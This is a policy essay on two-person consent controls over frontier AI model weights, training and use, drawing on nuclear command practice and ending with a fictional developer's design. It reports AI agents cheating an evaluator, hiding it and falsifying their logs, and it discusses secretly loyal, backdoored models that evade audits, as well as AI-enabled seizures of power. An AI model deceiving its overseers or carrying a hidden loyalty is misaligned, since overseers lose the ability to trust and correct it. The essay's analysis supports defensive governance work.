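At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to the weights of the company's most capable models must get a second person's approval. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4, describes this two-party control. The employee authenticates with a physical security key and gives a reason, and the second person authorizes the access at the time of the request. Access ends automatically after a limited period.

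OpenAI has published less detail. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists "multi-party approval" among the access controls on unreleased weights, along with encryption, logging and continuous monitoring, but the list does not specify how many people must approve or who they are. The two companies' rules are a poor guide to those at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, found that developers' policies share many elements but that each is unique.

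### Approving a request without watching the work

Like the military two-person concept, two-party control prevents anyone from getting access alone, but it is weaker once access is granted. In a no-lone zone, the second person stays for the whole task and must know it well enough to notice a wrong step. Anthropic's approver judges a request and may never see what the employee does next. An employee with a good reason could get approval honestly and then misuse the access, and the only remaining safeguards would be the time limit and the company's monitoring.

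Anthropic had a somewhat different danger in mind, and says two-party control makes an attacker who has taken over one employee's account less likely to reach the weights. For that purpose, the approver only has to notice a request that a colleague would not normally make.

Anthropic describes the approval as peer review, so the second person is apparently a colleague, not a superior or an outsider. Anthropic's October 2024 plans for these controls also included tools that would let researchers work without direct access to the weights. If few people need access, requests are rare and an approver has more reason to look at each one.

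The size of the group also matters in another way. Suppose anyone in it may request access or approve a colleague's request, and an attacker has an independent 1 percent chance of taking over each account. The attacker then needs any two accounts.

| People in the group | Chance of getting at least one account | Chance of getting at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 100 | 63 percent | 26 percent |

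Requiring a second account cuts the risk by a factor of more than 20 in a group of ten, but by only a little more than half in a group of 100. These figures are illustrative, and physical keys should make taking over an account much harder than they assume. Still, a developer that lets many people approve requests, so that somebody is always available, gives up much of the protection, and adding launch crews has the same drawback.

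### Acts other than getting at the weights

A person can misuse a model without directly accessing its weights. Someone inside the company might run it without the safeguards on the public version, alter its training so that it secretly favors one person, or change the software that decides who gets access. Other measures cover some of these acts. The table includes three documents from 2026: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk) and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* and *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

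| Act | Published measure | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access to the weights | Anthropic and OpenAI require another person's approval | Two people in a no-lone zone |
| Copying the weights out | Anthropic limits how fast data can leave | Coded locks |
| Changing the access system | Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes to security code | Two-person custody of critical components |
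| Changing how a model is trained | Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs; OpenAI thinks safety documents should be required before a training run continues | Legal review of strike plans |
| Using a model inside the company | OpenAI requires a review before staff use, then monitors the model | None |

The limit on outgoing data does most to guard against collusion. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes. Copying them would take a little over two days at 10 megabytes a second, or 23 days at 1 megabyte a second. Two employees who had approved each other's requests would still have to wait, and the security team would have that long to notice. Like a coded lock, the limit doesn't depend on the honesty of the people with access. Anthropic called its version preliminary in 2025 and expected to tighten it.

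The rule on code changes matters because anyone who can rewrite the access system can remove the second approver. For software that holds weights or runs security, Anthropic requires additional reviews of some changes, cryptographic signatures that show who made each change, and a designated team to own the most important parts. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes, which saves time, but Claude's check is only as independent as the people who configure it.

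No nuclear control matches the last row of the table because nobody uses nuclear weapons in routine work. Developers' staff use frontier models all the time, and work would stop if every use needed a second person's approval. Developers therefore monitor internal use, which may catch a wrong act only after it has happened.

None of this shows how often staff bypass the controls. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was still working on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses", so some existed. It did not describe them or say who could grant exceptions.

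### The insiders whom the standard leaves out

Anthropic built these controls to meet its own security standard, which required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it listed included criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and its own employees, though a footnote considerably narrows the commitment on employees.

The footnote classifies insiders by their access to systems that process model weights. A basic insider has no access, permanent or temporary, while a sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access. The standard covers basic insiders but excludes sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a foreign state. Skill and seniority don't affect the classification, so a junior engineer who can request an hour's access is a sophisticated insider. Read literally, the footnote would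 also make a chief executive who could not request access a basic insider.

By this definition, everyone who can make a request under two-party control is a sophisticated insider. The control may well deter them, but the standard did not guarantee that it would stop them. The Air Force's two-person rule is based on the opposite assumption, that the people with access are the ones to guard against.

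Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) widened the exclusion when it took effect on May 14, 2025. According to the company's log of changes, the standard had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change a minor revision, but it was a large one for anybody worried about insiders. It came in the same month that the company first applied the standard to a model.

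Leaving out these employees may also weaken the promise about outsiders. A commenter in an online debate about the standard pointed out that criminal hackers typically get in by taking over an insider's account, so a company that is vulnerable to its own technical staff may be vulnerable to hackers too. Two-party control partly addresses this because one stolen account is not enough to gain access, but it works well only if few people can request or approve access.

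When Anthropic announced the new protections, it said it would keep improving its defenses against more sophisticated insiders. It also described two-party authorization as an established practice at other security-conscious organizations.

### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

That online debate began in November 2025, when Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably violating its policy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude for customers in their data centers and therefore hold copies of the weights. Anthropic had promised to be robust against corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of the three companies ordered such a team to steal the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could probably succeed.

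Habryka did not think a theft was likely. He estimated a chance of around 6 percent that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He complained that Anthropic was not keeping a specific promise it had made.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its standard in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but said he could not discuss particular partners. A second Anthropic employee defended the company differently, arguing that people at a partner company who had authorized access to the weights were also insiders, so a theft ordered by the partner's executives fell outside the standard. The employee cited a US government definition of insider threats, which seemed to support this broader use of "insider."

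Habryka answered that nearly everyone who read the policy took "insiders" to mean people who worked at Anthropic, perhaps 50 to 100 of them with access, and that counting everyone at the cloud companies who could access the machines would bring the number to 2,000 or 3,000. The employee doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorized access, but could not explain why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights" when the employee had in mind authorized access to the weights themselves.

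That concession reopened the dispute. By the employee's definition, a data center manager who can reach the machines but has no permission to access the weights would not be a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic had promised to stop such a person. The employee thought, but was not confident, that the manager would find it quite difficult to steal the weights.

Another commenter defended the hardware, arguing that Amazon's system gives no employee, however senior, a way to access customers' data, and that an outside security firm found no gaps in that claim. Someone who can physically reach a server therefore can't necessarily get into it. Habryka replied that people with unlimited physical access to machines have a long record of breaking into them, and that Anthropic itself had published a paper on the stronger protections data centers would need.

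Habryka's reading fits the text better, because the footnote about insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", which is an odd way to refer to executives at Google. The bad definition doesn't prove that Anthropic violated the standard, though. If the cloud companies' hardware is as secure as its defenders believe, Anthropic was meeting the standard even on Habryka's reading, but outsiders could not tell because the details of the partnerships are secret.

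The employee promised to push for a clearer policy and doubted that so much detail had been a good idea. The 2026 policy is less detailed. Anthropic now commits to keeping protections at least as strong as those of 2025. At that level, it aims to have a strong argument that individuals and relatively small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing a model. A theft by a large cloud company would hardly count against that aim. The new wording fits the danger the employee was worried about, but it gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

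### The NSA's rule for system administrators

Two-person rules were used in computing before AI developers adopted them. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. That month the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress that the NSA was introducing a two-person rule for its system administrators. Ordinary access controls do little to restrain system administrators, because they maintain the computers and set other users' permissions. Engineers who run an AI developer's computing clusters are in much the same position.

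The NSA was slow to put its safeguards in place. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not consistently locked its server racks or meaningfully reduced the number of people with special access. Two years later the NSA's own inspector general reported that the agency had not properly implemented two-person access controls in its data centers and equipment rooms.

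These findings show that a wealthy and secretive agency, with a recent disaster to motivate it, had still not fully applied a two-person rule five years after announcing one. They don't show that the rule fails where an organization follows it. The public learned of the incomplete adoption because inspectors with a legal right of entry checked. An AI company's description of its own controls is weaker evidence than such an inspection.

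### Whether any rule reaches the chief executive

As written, Anthropic's two-party control applies to "any employee" who needs the weights, which would include its chief executive. But a chief executive seldom needs the weights, because it would be easier to tell a team to train a model differently, or to use an internal version with fewer restrictions.

Anthropic's 2026 policy addresses this danger with a recommendation that applies once AI could replace all of a company's researchers at a competitive cost or has dramatically sped up AI progress. At that point, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the most access could not use its models to do much more catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects this to require controls or monitoring on the most privileged engineers and everyone else "up to and including the company's CEO".

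The company does not commit to doing this alone, arguing that the world might be less safe if a careful developer held back while others went ahead. That is a reasonable argument against pausing development unilaterally, since a company that pauses falls behind its competitors. It is a much weaker argument for leaving a chief executive unrestrained, because a rule that stopped one person from secretly misusing a model would barely slow the company down.

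Anthropic does make two firmer commitments. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument for safety along the lines of its recommendations, and will delay its work as needed. It also plans to record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for worrying behavior by insiders, among other things. These searches could catch an executive, provided the people who receive the alerts don't answer to that executive.

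The policy also has a two-person rule that includes the chief executive, although it covers decisions about risk and not the use of a model. Anthropic publishes a report on the dangers of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, must both approve the report, and they decide whether development and deployment may go ahead. The policy's governance section does not specify who can dismiss the officer. If the chief executive can, the rule has the same weakness as a defense secretary's veto over the president, who can dismiss the secretary.

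In one case the chief executive needs approval from people who are not on the staff. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that competitors' models already create similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's mission, must both explicitly approve the report. This is the strongest check in the policy, but it applies only if somebody first decides that the argument depends heavily on that claim. The chief executive also can't rewrite the policy alone, because the board must approve changes after consulting the trust.

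OpenAI's rules on insiders are more general. The same 2026 framework lists screening and training for employees and contractors, monitoring for unusual activity, and limits on what models can connect to. These measures presumably apply to executives, since they are employees, but none is specific to people who can give orders to the security team. The process for changing the framework is also looser than Anthropic's. OpenAI's legal staff run it and present important changes to a committee of the board "for oversight", which is a weaker requirement than the committee's approval.

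### OpenAI's review before staff use

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI set out its newest safeguards, which divide a model's life into research, use by OpenAI staff, and release to outsiders, and require a review before each move to the next stage. The first review is the more unusual because it comes before any public release. During research, models train without an internet connection, and monitors automatically stop the job if a model reaches the internet anyway, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

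How much the review restrains OpenAI's leaders depends on whether the reviewers can say no. The company's earlier rules, in its *Preparedness Framework v2* from April 2025, give safety reviewers no veto, much as the defense secretary has none over a nuclear launch. A Safety Advisory Group made up of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs before deployment, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

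OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite this framework. If the new review leaves the final decision with the same leaders, it will make careless decisions less likely but will not stop a leader who is determined to ignore the reviewers. It would still create a written record of their advice, and a leader who ignored it would have to explain why to the board committee.

### Who can halt a job, and who can restart it

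Stopping a model takes much less agreement than releasing one. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published on November 9, describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model in training and can raise an alert or pause the job themselves, depending on the risk. Each time a job requests more output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and blocks the request if someone has halted the job. The delay comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

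So a halt can happen without any human's consent. This is sensible because a mistaken halt wastes some computing time, while missing a necessary one could do far more harm. For the same reason, a two-person rule should not apply to halts.

The system also fails safe. If Control Room breaks down, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. The "always" requirement rules this out for nuclear forces, but an AI developer has no comparable need to keep a research job running. Sabotaging Control Room would not free a halted model. A person who wanted to do that would have to change the software that checks permissions, so the rules on who may approve changes to that software matter as much as the halt system.

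A second person's consent would be most useful when deciding whether to restart a training run or let it continue after an alert. Under procedures described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), an alert reaches the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. The teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and must pause the run if they can't. A worrying run could therefore continue for about an hour unless a monitor paused it first. The default is to pause, but researchers have an interest in keeping their run going, so the procedure protects much better if the safety team has to agree that the alarm is false than if any one team can dismiss it.

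### Whether outsiders can check

Both companies give some outsiders access. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Such access could let outsiders check whether an announced control actually operates, which they can't do by reading a published policy.

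About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it has followed its policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. It must also have an outside reviewer examine its risk report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust must approve the reviewer and can demand a review at other times. At least 200 employees see the full report, so an executive who misled the public about it would need many people to keep quiet.

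These outsiders can evaluate controls and criticize decisions, but they cannot withhold consent. The companies invited them in under voluntary policies, whereas the inspectors who found the gaps at the NSA had a legal right to be there.

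## Consent requirements that could bind an AI developer's leaders

The danger of having no outside veto depends on what a chief executive could do with a frontier model without anyone else's agreement. Forethought argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy.

### How a leader could stop needing other people

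In a 2025 Forethought report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could free leaders from depending on people who can refuse them, by giving them obedient AI workers, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the best models.

An AI workforce might openly obey one leader. A president could insist that military robots follow the commander in chief, and the government could rush to deploy them because of rivalry with another country, before anyone had settled how they should respond to an illegal order. A less dramatic version could happen at an AI developer. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want ethical limits, but managers argue that these would slow the work. The system would then help the company's leaders with unethical but legal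 acts, which might include planting a hidden loyalty in the next model.

A model with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve its users while working for one person. A chief executive could order an AI workforce to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could pass it to their successors, until secretly loyal systems were running government offices or weapons.

Leaders could also keep the best models for themselves. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading company could afford to run at least a million AI workers, if AI by then used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. An executive with sole use of them would have more help with hacking, weapons design and political strategy than any rival. They could also hide an AI system's loyalty to the executive from auditors who had only weaker models.

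In each case, the leader no longer needs people who might refuse. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024, which probably prevented something worse. Refusal also limits what a company's leaders can do. Suppose that planting a loyalty takes 20 engineers, and that each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that none of them does is about 12 percent. It rises to 73 percent if AI does most of the work and the leader needs only three engineers, and to 100 percent if the leader needs none.

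*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes experiments on models of three sizes that researchers had deliberately given a secret loyalty. Auditors without access to the models' inner workings mostly missed it. Knowing whom the model favored helped them, but their success rate stayed low. But monitoring the training data reliably identified the examples that had planted the loyalty. An outside approver who can talk to a model but can't see its training data would therefore be a poor check on a chief executive.

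These loyalties were narrow. In *AI Integrity* (June 2026), Banerjee and Aarne judged that models were not yet aware or capable enough to scheme on somebody's behalf across many situations, but might be soon. In *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues recount a United Nations panel's finding that between May and July that year, AI agents at OpenAI cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Those agents had no secret master, but their attempt to deceive their overseers made such scheming look closer.

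A coup would still require many things to go wrong, including an army or a government using disloyal systems. Forethought makes no claim about how many leaders would attempt one. The case for a consent requirement doesn't depend on many leaders trying, because it would also stop smaller abuses, such as an executive secretly using an unrestricted model against a rival.

### Who has proposed a second consent

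Forethought recommends that developers limit the use of models without guardrails, meaning the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. One way would be to require several people's permission. It also recommends that several people review all the code for building a model. Separate human teams would control separate stages of the work, even after AI could do all of it, because somebody who controlled only one stage would find it much harder to plant a hidden loyalty in the model. Forethought admits that two people could still conspire, with one writing malicious code and the other approving it.

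Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that developers could borrow ideas for limiting access from the dual control of nuclear weapons. Their primer for Apollo Research, an AI safety group, covers internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own models inside the company. They cite Air Force documents from 2013 and 2020, but the suggestion takes up one sentence and does not specify how many people should approve what. They say much more about a board that would decide whether staff may use a new model at all, and then who may use it and for what. The board could include independent experts, or government officials if the models became a matter of national security.

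In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken over development of the most advanced AI. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal power to approve or reject important steps, particularly training new models and giving them wider permissions.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor who doesn't answer to the chief executive to be able to stop training runs above a set size, the release of models above a set level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. All the developers would pay into a fund to cover the cost, so no company could cut off the money. The proposal would also require two keys for decisions that can't be undone, and it counts letting a system run when it acts faster than people can respond as one of these. Three of the four disclose that they work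 on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have an interest in the idea.

For autonomous weapons, Forethought suggests multi-party authorization and a limit on how much force any one person can command. In an army of robots, these measures would partly replace the check that soldiers' consciences provide now.

Most of these proposals don't specify how many people must agree or how anyone would enforce the rule against the person at the top. Experience with nuclear weapons can help answer both questions, but only where the two situations are alike.

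### Testing the nuclear comparison

A nuclear launch is a single act, and no American president has ordered one since 1945. But people use AI models continuously, so a consent requirement has to cover the few acts that determine what people can later do with a model, such as training it or removing its guardrails.

A bigger difference is that model weights can be copied. Stealing a warhead leaves a gap in the inventory, while copying weights leaves the original in place and lets the thief make more copies. Once an unencrypted copy is on machines outside the developer's control, the approvers can't prevent its use by refusing consent, whereas a coded lock can still prevent the use of a stolen nuclear weapon.

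Unlike a missile crew, an AI developer writes, runs and repairs its own access system, and the engineers who maintain it answer to the chief executive. Requiring more approvers doesn't help if one administrator can remove the requirement, so someone outside the company has to control part of the enforcement.

Other differences make a consent requirement easier to impose on an AI developer's leader. Senator Rubio and Knight-Boyle both worried about unelected people blocking an elected president. A chief executive has no electoral mandate, and boards and shareholders already limit a chief executive's power. The Constitution doesn't make a chief executive commander in chief, so a company can bind its leader through its charter or a contract. This advantage would shrink if the government took over development, as Hastings-Woodhouse imagines, because a president might then claim that the board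 was interfering with executive power.

Developers also rarely have to make decisions about a model within minutes. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and waiting a day for consent seldom matters. The "always" side of the always/never dilemma is the main obstacle to requiring a second person's consent for nuclear retaliation. It is weak at an AI company, so the company can require more people to agree and can treat silence as a refusal.

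An AI developer can test its approvers by mixing improper requests with real ones and counting how many of the improper ones they approve. Missile crews, by contrast, have only had exercises, so nobody knows what they would do with a real launch order.

### What a consent requirement might cost

A developer that waits for consent may fall behind one that doesn't. To address this, Rosenbacke and colleagues would have the power to stop training take effect only after a set number of developers had signed up. That condition makes sense for a power that could cancel a product. A rule against secret misuse would slow a developer much less, because an honest leader would normally get consent within a day or so. Keeping delays short also protects the rule because, as Forethought points out, a leader can more easily justify removing a safeguard that slows everybody down.

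Even a day's delay can matter in cyber defense. If a new model could find flaws in software that hospitals and banks depend on, their defenders would want to use it before attackers had something similar. Forethought thinks such abilities should go first to people who protect critical systems, with several others monitoring their use. It would exclude a developer's own executives from these first users. Any consent requirement needs a fast route for such cases, but a leader must not be able to use that route simply by declaring an emergency.

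Approval can also become a habit, because a person who receives a hundred requests a day will soon stop reading them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them, which is more informative than the number of approvals. A year with no changed decisions would mean either that every request was excellent or that nobody was checking.

Outside approvers need to know secrets, and some may leak them. If eight outsiders each had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 8 percent. Developers can reduce this risk by having approvers read sensitive material only on company premises. Publishing how the safeguards work is also risky. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers give regulators the details of their defenses against insiders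 mainly in confidence, because a malicious insider could exploit those details.

Giving a government a veto could do more damage than a leak. According to Forethought, an executive order gives parts of the US government access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. If the same officials also had to consent to each new model, they could withhold consent until the developer trained one that favored the president. Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, so no government should be able to approve or block these acts alone. It would be safer for a government to be one of several parties that share the decision.

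Forethought concedes that a determined leader might still get around all of this, but it expects many leaders to be opportunists who would consider seizing power only if an easy chance came up. It gives the example of a leader who has no intention of seizing power until learning from an unrestricted model that it would serve the leader's aims, and who then uses the model to plan it. Restricting access to such models could prevent the attempt.

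### Splitting a key among several people

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret number among n people so that any k of them can recover it, while fewer than k learn nothing about it. The method enforces a k-of-n rule mathematically. When k is 2, it uses a straight line, because it takes two points to determine a line.

Suppose the secret key is 7. Whoever splits it picks a random slope, say 3, and writes

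f(x) = 7 + 3x modulo 11

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11, much as a clock does with 12. The secret is the value at x = 0. The formula gives 10 at x = 1, 13 at x = 2 and 16 at x = 3, which leave remainders of 10, 2 and 5. Three people each receive one of these remainders as a share, along with its value of x.

Any two holders can recover the key. From x = 1 to x = 2 the value changes from 10 to 2, a change of −8, which is 3 modulo 11. The slope is therefore 3, and stepping back from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the key, 10 − 3 = 7. The holders of 2 and 5 also find a slope of 3, and stepping back twice from x = 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The holders of 10 and 5 find a change of −5, which is 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so the slope is again 3 and the key is 7.

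A person with only one share learns nothing about the secret. The person whose share is 10 knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 10 modulo 11. A secret of 0 would fit a slope of 10, a secret of 1 would fit a slope of 9, and every other possible secret would also fit exactly one slope. Since the slope was random, every secret from 0 to 10 is still equally likely. Real keys are far larger numbers, and a rule that requires three people uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

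The method protects a key only while it is in pieces. A computer has to reassemble the key to decrypt a model's weights, and whoever controls that computer can keep the key and use it again without asking anyone. Changing the key afterward doesn't help if that person has already copied the decrypted weights. The people who hold the pieces also can't control what happens to the model once it is running, and they have to trust that whoever split the key destroyed the original.

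Threshold signatures, a related technique, avoid rebuilding the key. Each holder uses a share to sign a particular request, and k of these partial signatures combine into one signature that a machine can check. Each new request needs k new partial signatures, so consent covers only one request. This suits an AI developer better, but it works only if the machines reject unsigned requests.

### Chips that need a license to run

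An engineer who can rewrite the access software can make it accept unsigned requests. Hardware licensing would move the check into the chips that train and run the models. Each chip would store a public key, which can check signatures but not create them, and keep a protected count of the work it has done. A license would be a short signed message naming the chip, an amount of computing and an expiry date. When the license runs out, the chip would stop until it received a new one with enough signatures.

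Licenses that expire would limit a leader who had obtained consent dishonestly. If each license lasted a week, the approvers could end a misused training run within a week by not renewing the license. The chips could not detect what they were being used for, however, so a license granted for honest research would also permit a dishonest project of the same size. The chips' manufacturer would also gain power, because it could probably issue an update that removed the license check.

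The technology is immature, though it builds on a familiar technique. Many chips already verify signatures on their own basic software when they start. But a licensing system would have to work across many thousands of chips owned by the company it is meant to restrain, and that company's staff can physically open them. Hastings-Woodhouse lists hardware mechanisms only as something a government project could explore, mainly for checking compliance with international agreements. OpenAI's Control Room already blocks output from jobs without permission, but through software that OpenAI maintains. For now, a consent requirement has to rely mostly on software and on outsiders who would notice if somebody changed it.

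### One design, for a fictional developer

Northmoor is an invented company whose newest model can do most of the company's research. Its board has created five outside keys for threshold signatures, and nobody on the company's payroll may hold one. Staff approvers come from different teams and report to different managers, whom the chief executive can't dismiss without the board's agreement. The chief executive may request any of the four acts below but may not approve any of them.

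| Act that needs consent | Staff approvals | Outside keys | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a copy of the weights off the secure machines | 2: security and safety | 3 of 5 | A copy beyond anyone's control |
| Using models without guardrails for more than 1 percent of the company's computing in a week | 2: research and safety | 2 of 5 | An AI workforce that obeys one person |
| Training a new model, or changing whose instructions it follows | 2: data auditing and safety | 3 of 5 | A hidden loyalty |
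| Limiting a new model to fewer than 50 people for more than 30 days | 1: safety | 3 of 5 | Exclusive access |

Unusually, Northmoor needs consent to keep a new model restricted, not to share it. Forethought wants employees and auditors to have the same research models as their leaders, so that nobody can plant a loyalty too sophisticated for the others to find. The 1 percent limit covers the whole company's use, so a leader can't avoid it by splitting a large job into small ones.

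Suppose that each outside key holder has a 10 percent chance of wrongly agreeing to a bad request and a 90 percent chance of answering an ordinary one within a day, independently of the others. If two of five must agree, a bad request gets enough outside keys about 8 percent of the time. If three must agree, that falls to 0.9 percent, while the chance of getting enough answers within a day falls only from 99.95 to 99.1 percent. A missile force might not accept even that small added risk of delay, but Northmoor can repeat a request the next day. It requires only two keys for models without guardrails because safety researchers often need those models.

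The approvers must be able to recognize a wrong act, as the Air Force requires of its two-person teams. For a training run, they see the data, the code and the written rules for the model's behavior, and any later addition needs their consent too. They will need AI to review this much material. If they all used Northmoor's own model, a loyalty already hidden in it could mislead all of them, so the outside holders use models from other developers.

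Any one member of the safety or security team can stop a job. Northmoor allows one emergency shortcut for starting a job. During a serious cyberattack, a security approver and one outside key holder can together let named defenders use a model without guardrails for 72 hours. The chief executive can't be one of the defenders, and only the full number of approvers can extend the period or allow the shortcut to be used again within 90 days. There is no shortcut for moving weights or training models. The company has already set up encrypted backup sites, so even a fire at a data center would not require copying weights in a hurry.

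A separate system logs every request, every approval or refusal, and what the job then did. AI agents never write their own logs because, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's agents falsified theirs during the 2026 incident. The outside key holders receive copies immediately, so nobody at Northmoor can delete the only record. As Forethought recommends, they also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model so they can check that the model in use is the one they approved. A matching fingerprint rules out later tampering, but not a loyalty that somebody planted during training.

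A leader who disliked these rules would try to change them first, so loosening them takes more consent than any of the four acts. It requires a majority of the board, four of the five outside keys, and 60 days' public notice, during which the old rules still apply. Replacing a key holder or altering the software that checks signatures counts as loosening. With the same 10 percent chance of error for each holder, at least four holders would approve a bad change only about once in 2,200 attempts. The board can tighten the rules immediately by an ordinary vote.

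A very capable model could still find a flaw in Northmoor's access system before anyone else does, and a leader could use it to bypass the approvers, however many there are. Forethought proposes having a team regularly try to get hold of an unrestricted model and plant a loyalty, under conditions as realistic as possible.

### Who could hold the outside keys

Two bodies limit Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, though neither has a consent power of this kind. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, describes both. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects and can remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters.

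The founders' share follows a k-of-n rule, under which most of the founders must agree on how to vote it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if they can't, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. Amodei needs the agreement of three of the other six founders to direct the share. They are hardly independent of him, since they founded the company together and one of them, its president Daniela, is his sister. The share lapses if the number of founders still at the company stays below three for 90 days.

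The trust is more independent and has no expiry date. It could probably get a chief executive dismissed through the directors it elects. But dismissal is slow and depends on the trustees learning what the executive has done, so they could not use it to stop someone who was about to copy the weights.

The trust's limited AI expertise is also a weakness. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who helped design the trust, said that it brought together experts in AI and ethics. By October 2026 its four trustees were the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. These trustees would need their own technical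 staff to judge a training run.

Mowshowitz also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. A chief executive would need a large coalition to do this, which is some protection. That protection would weaken if AI replaced most of the employees, because fewer people would have to agree.

Even a body with full legal authority can lose a confrontation with a popular leader. Stix and colleagues cite OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who removed him left the board. A key holder has an easier task because they can refuse to sign without having to find a new chief executive or win over the staff.

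| Possible key holder | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trust without a financial stake | The chief executive can't dismiss it alone | It may lack technical staff |
| Founders | They know the company well | They are close to the chief executive |
| Supervisor paid from a common fund | Full-time experts, independent of any one company | Developers would have to create it |
| Cloud company | It controls the machines | It may be an investor or a competitor |
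| Government agency | It has legal powers of inspection | Politicians could misuse its key |
| Allied government | It is outside domestic politics | It has interests of its own |

Forethought raises the possibility of international agreements like the Quebec Agreement of 1943. Britain's right of consent under that agreement was only a promise and didn't last, but Britain kept its keys to the Thor missiles for as long as the missiles were in service. An allied government that wanted a lasting say over a developer's models should therefore ask for a technical means of blocking their use.

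Northmoor could give one key each to a trust, a common supervisor, a cloud company, an agency that answers to the legislature, and an allied government. The founders would not get a key, because they already have influence inside the company. If an act required three of the five keys, no holder could approve it alone, and blocking it would take three refusals. A president who controlled the agency and frightened the cloud company would still have only two of the keys.
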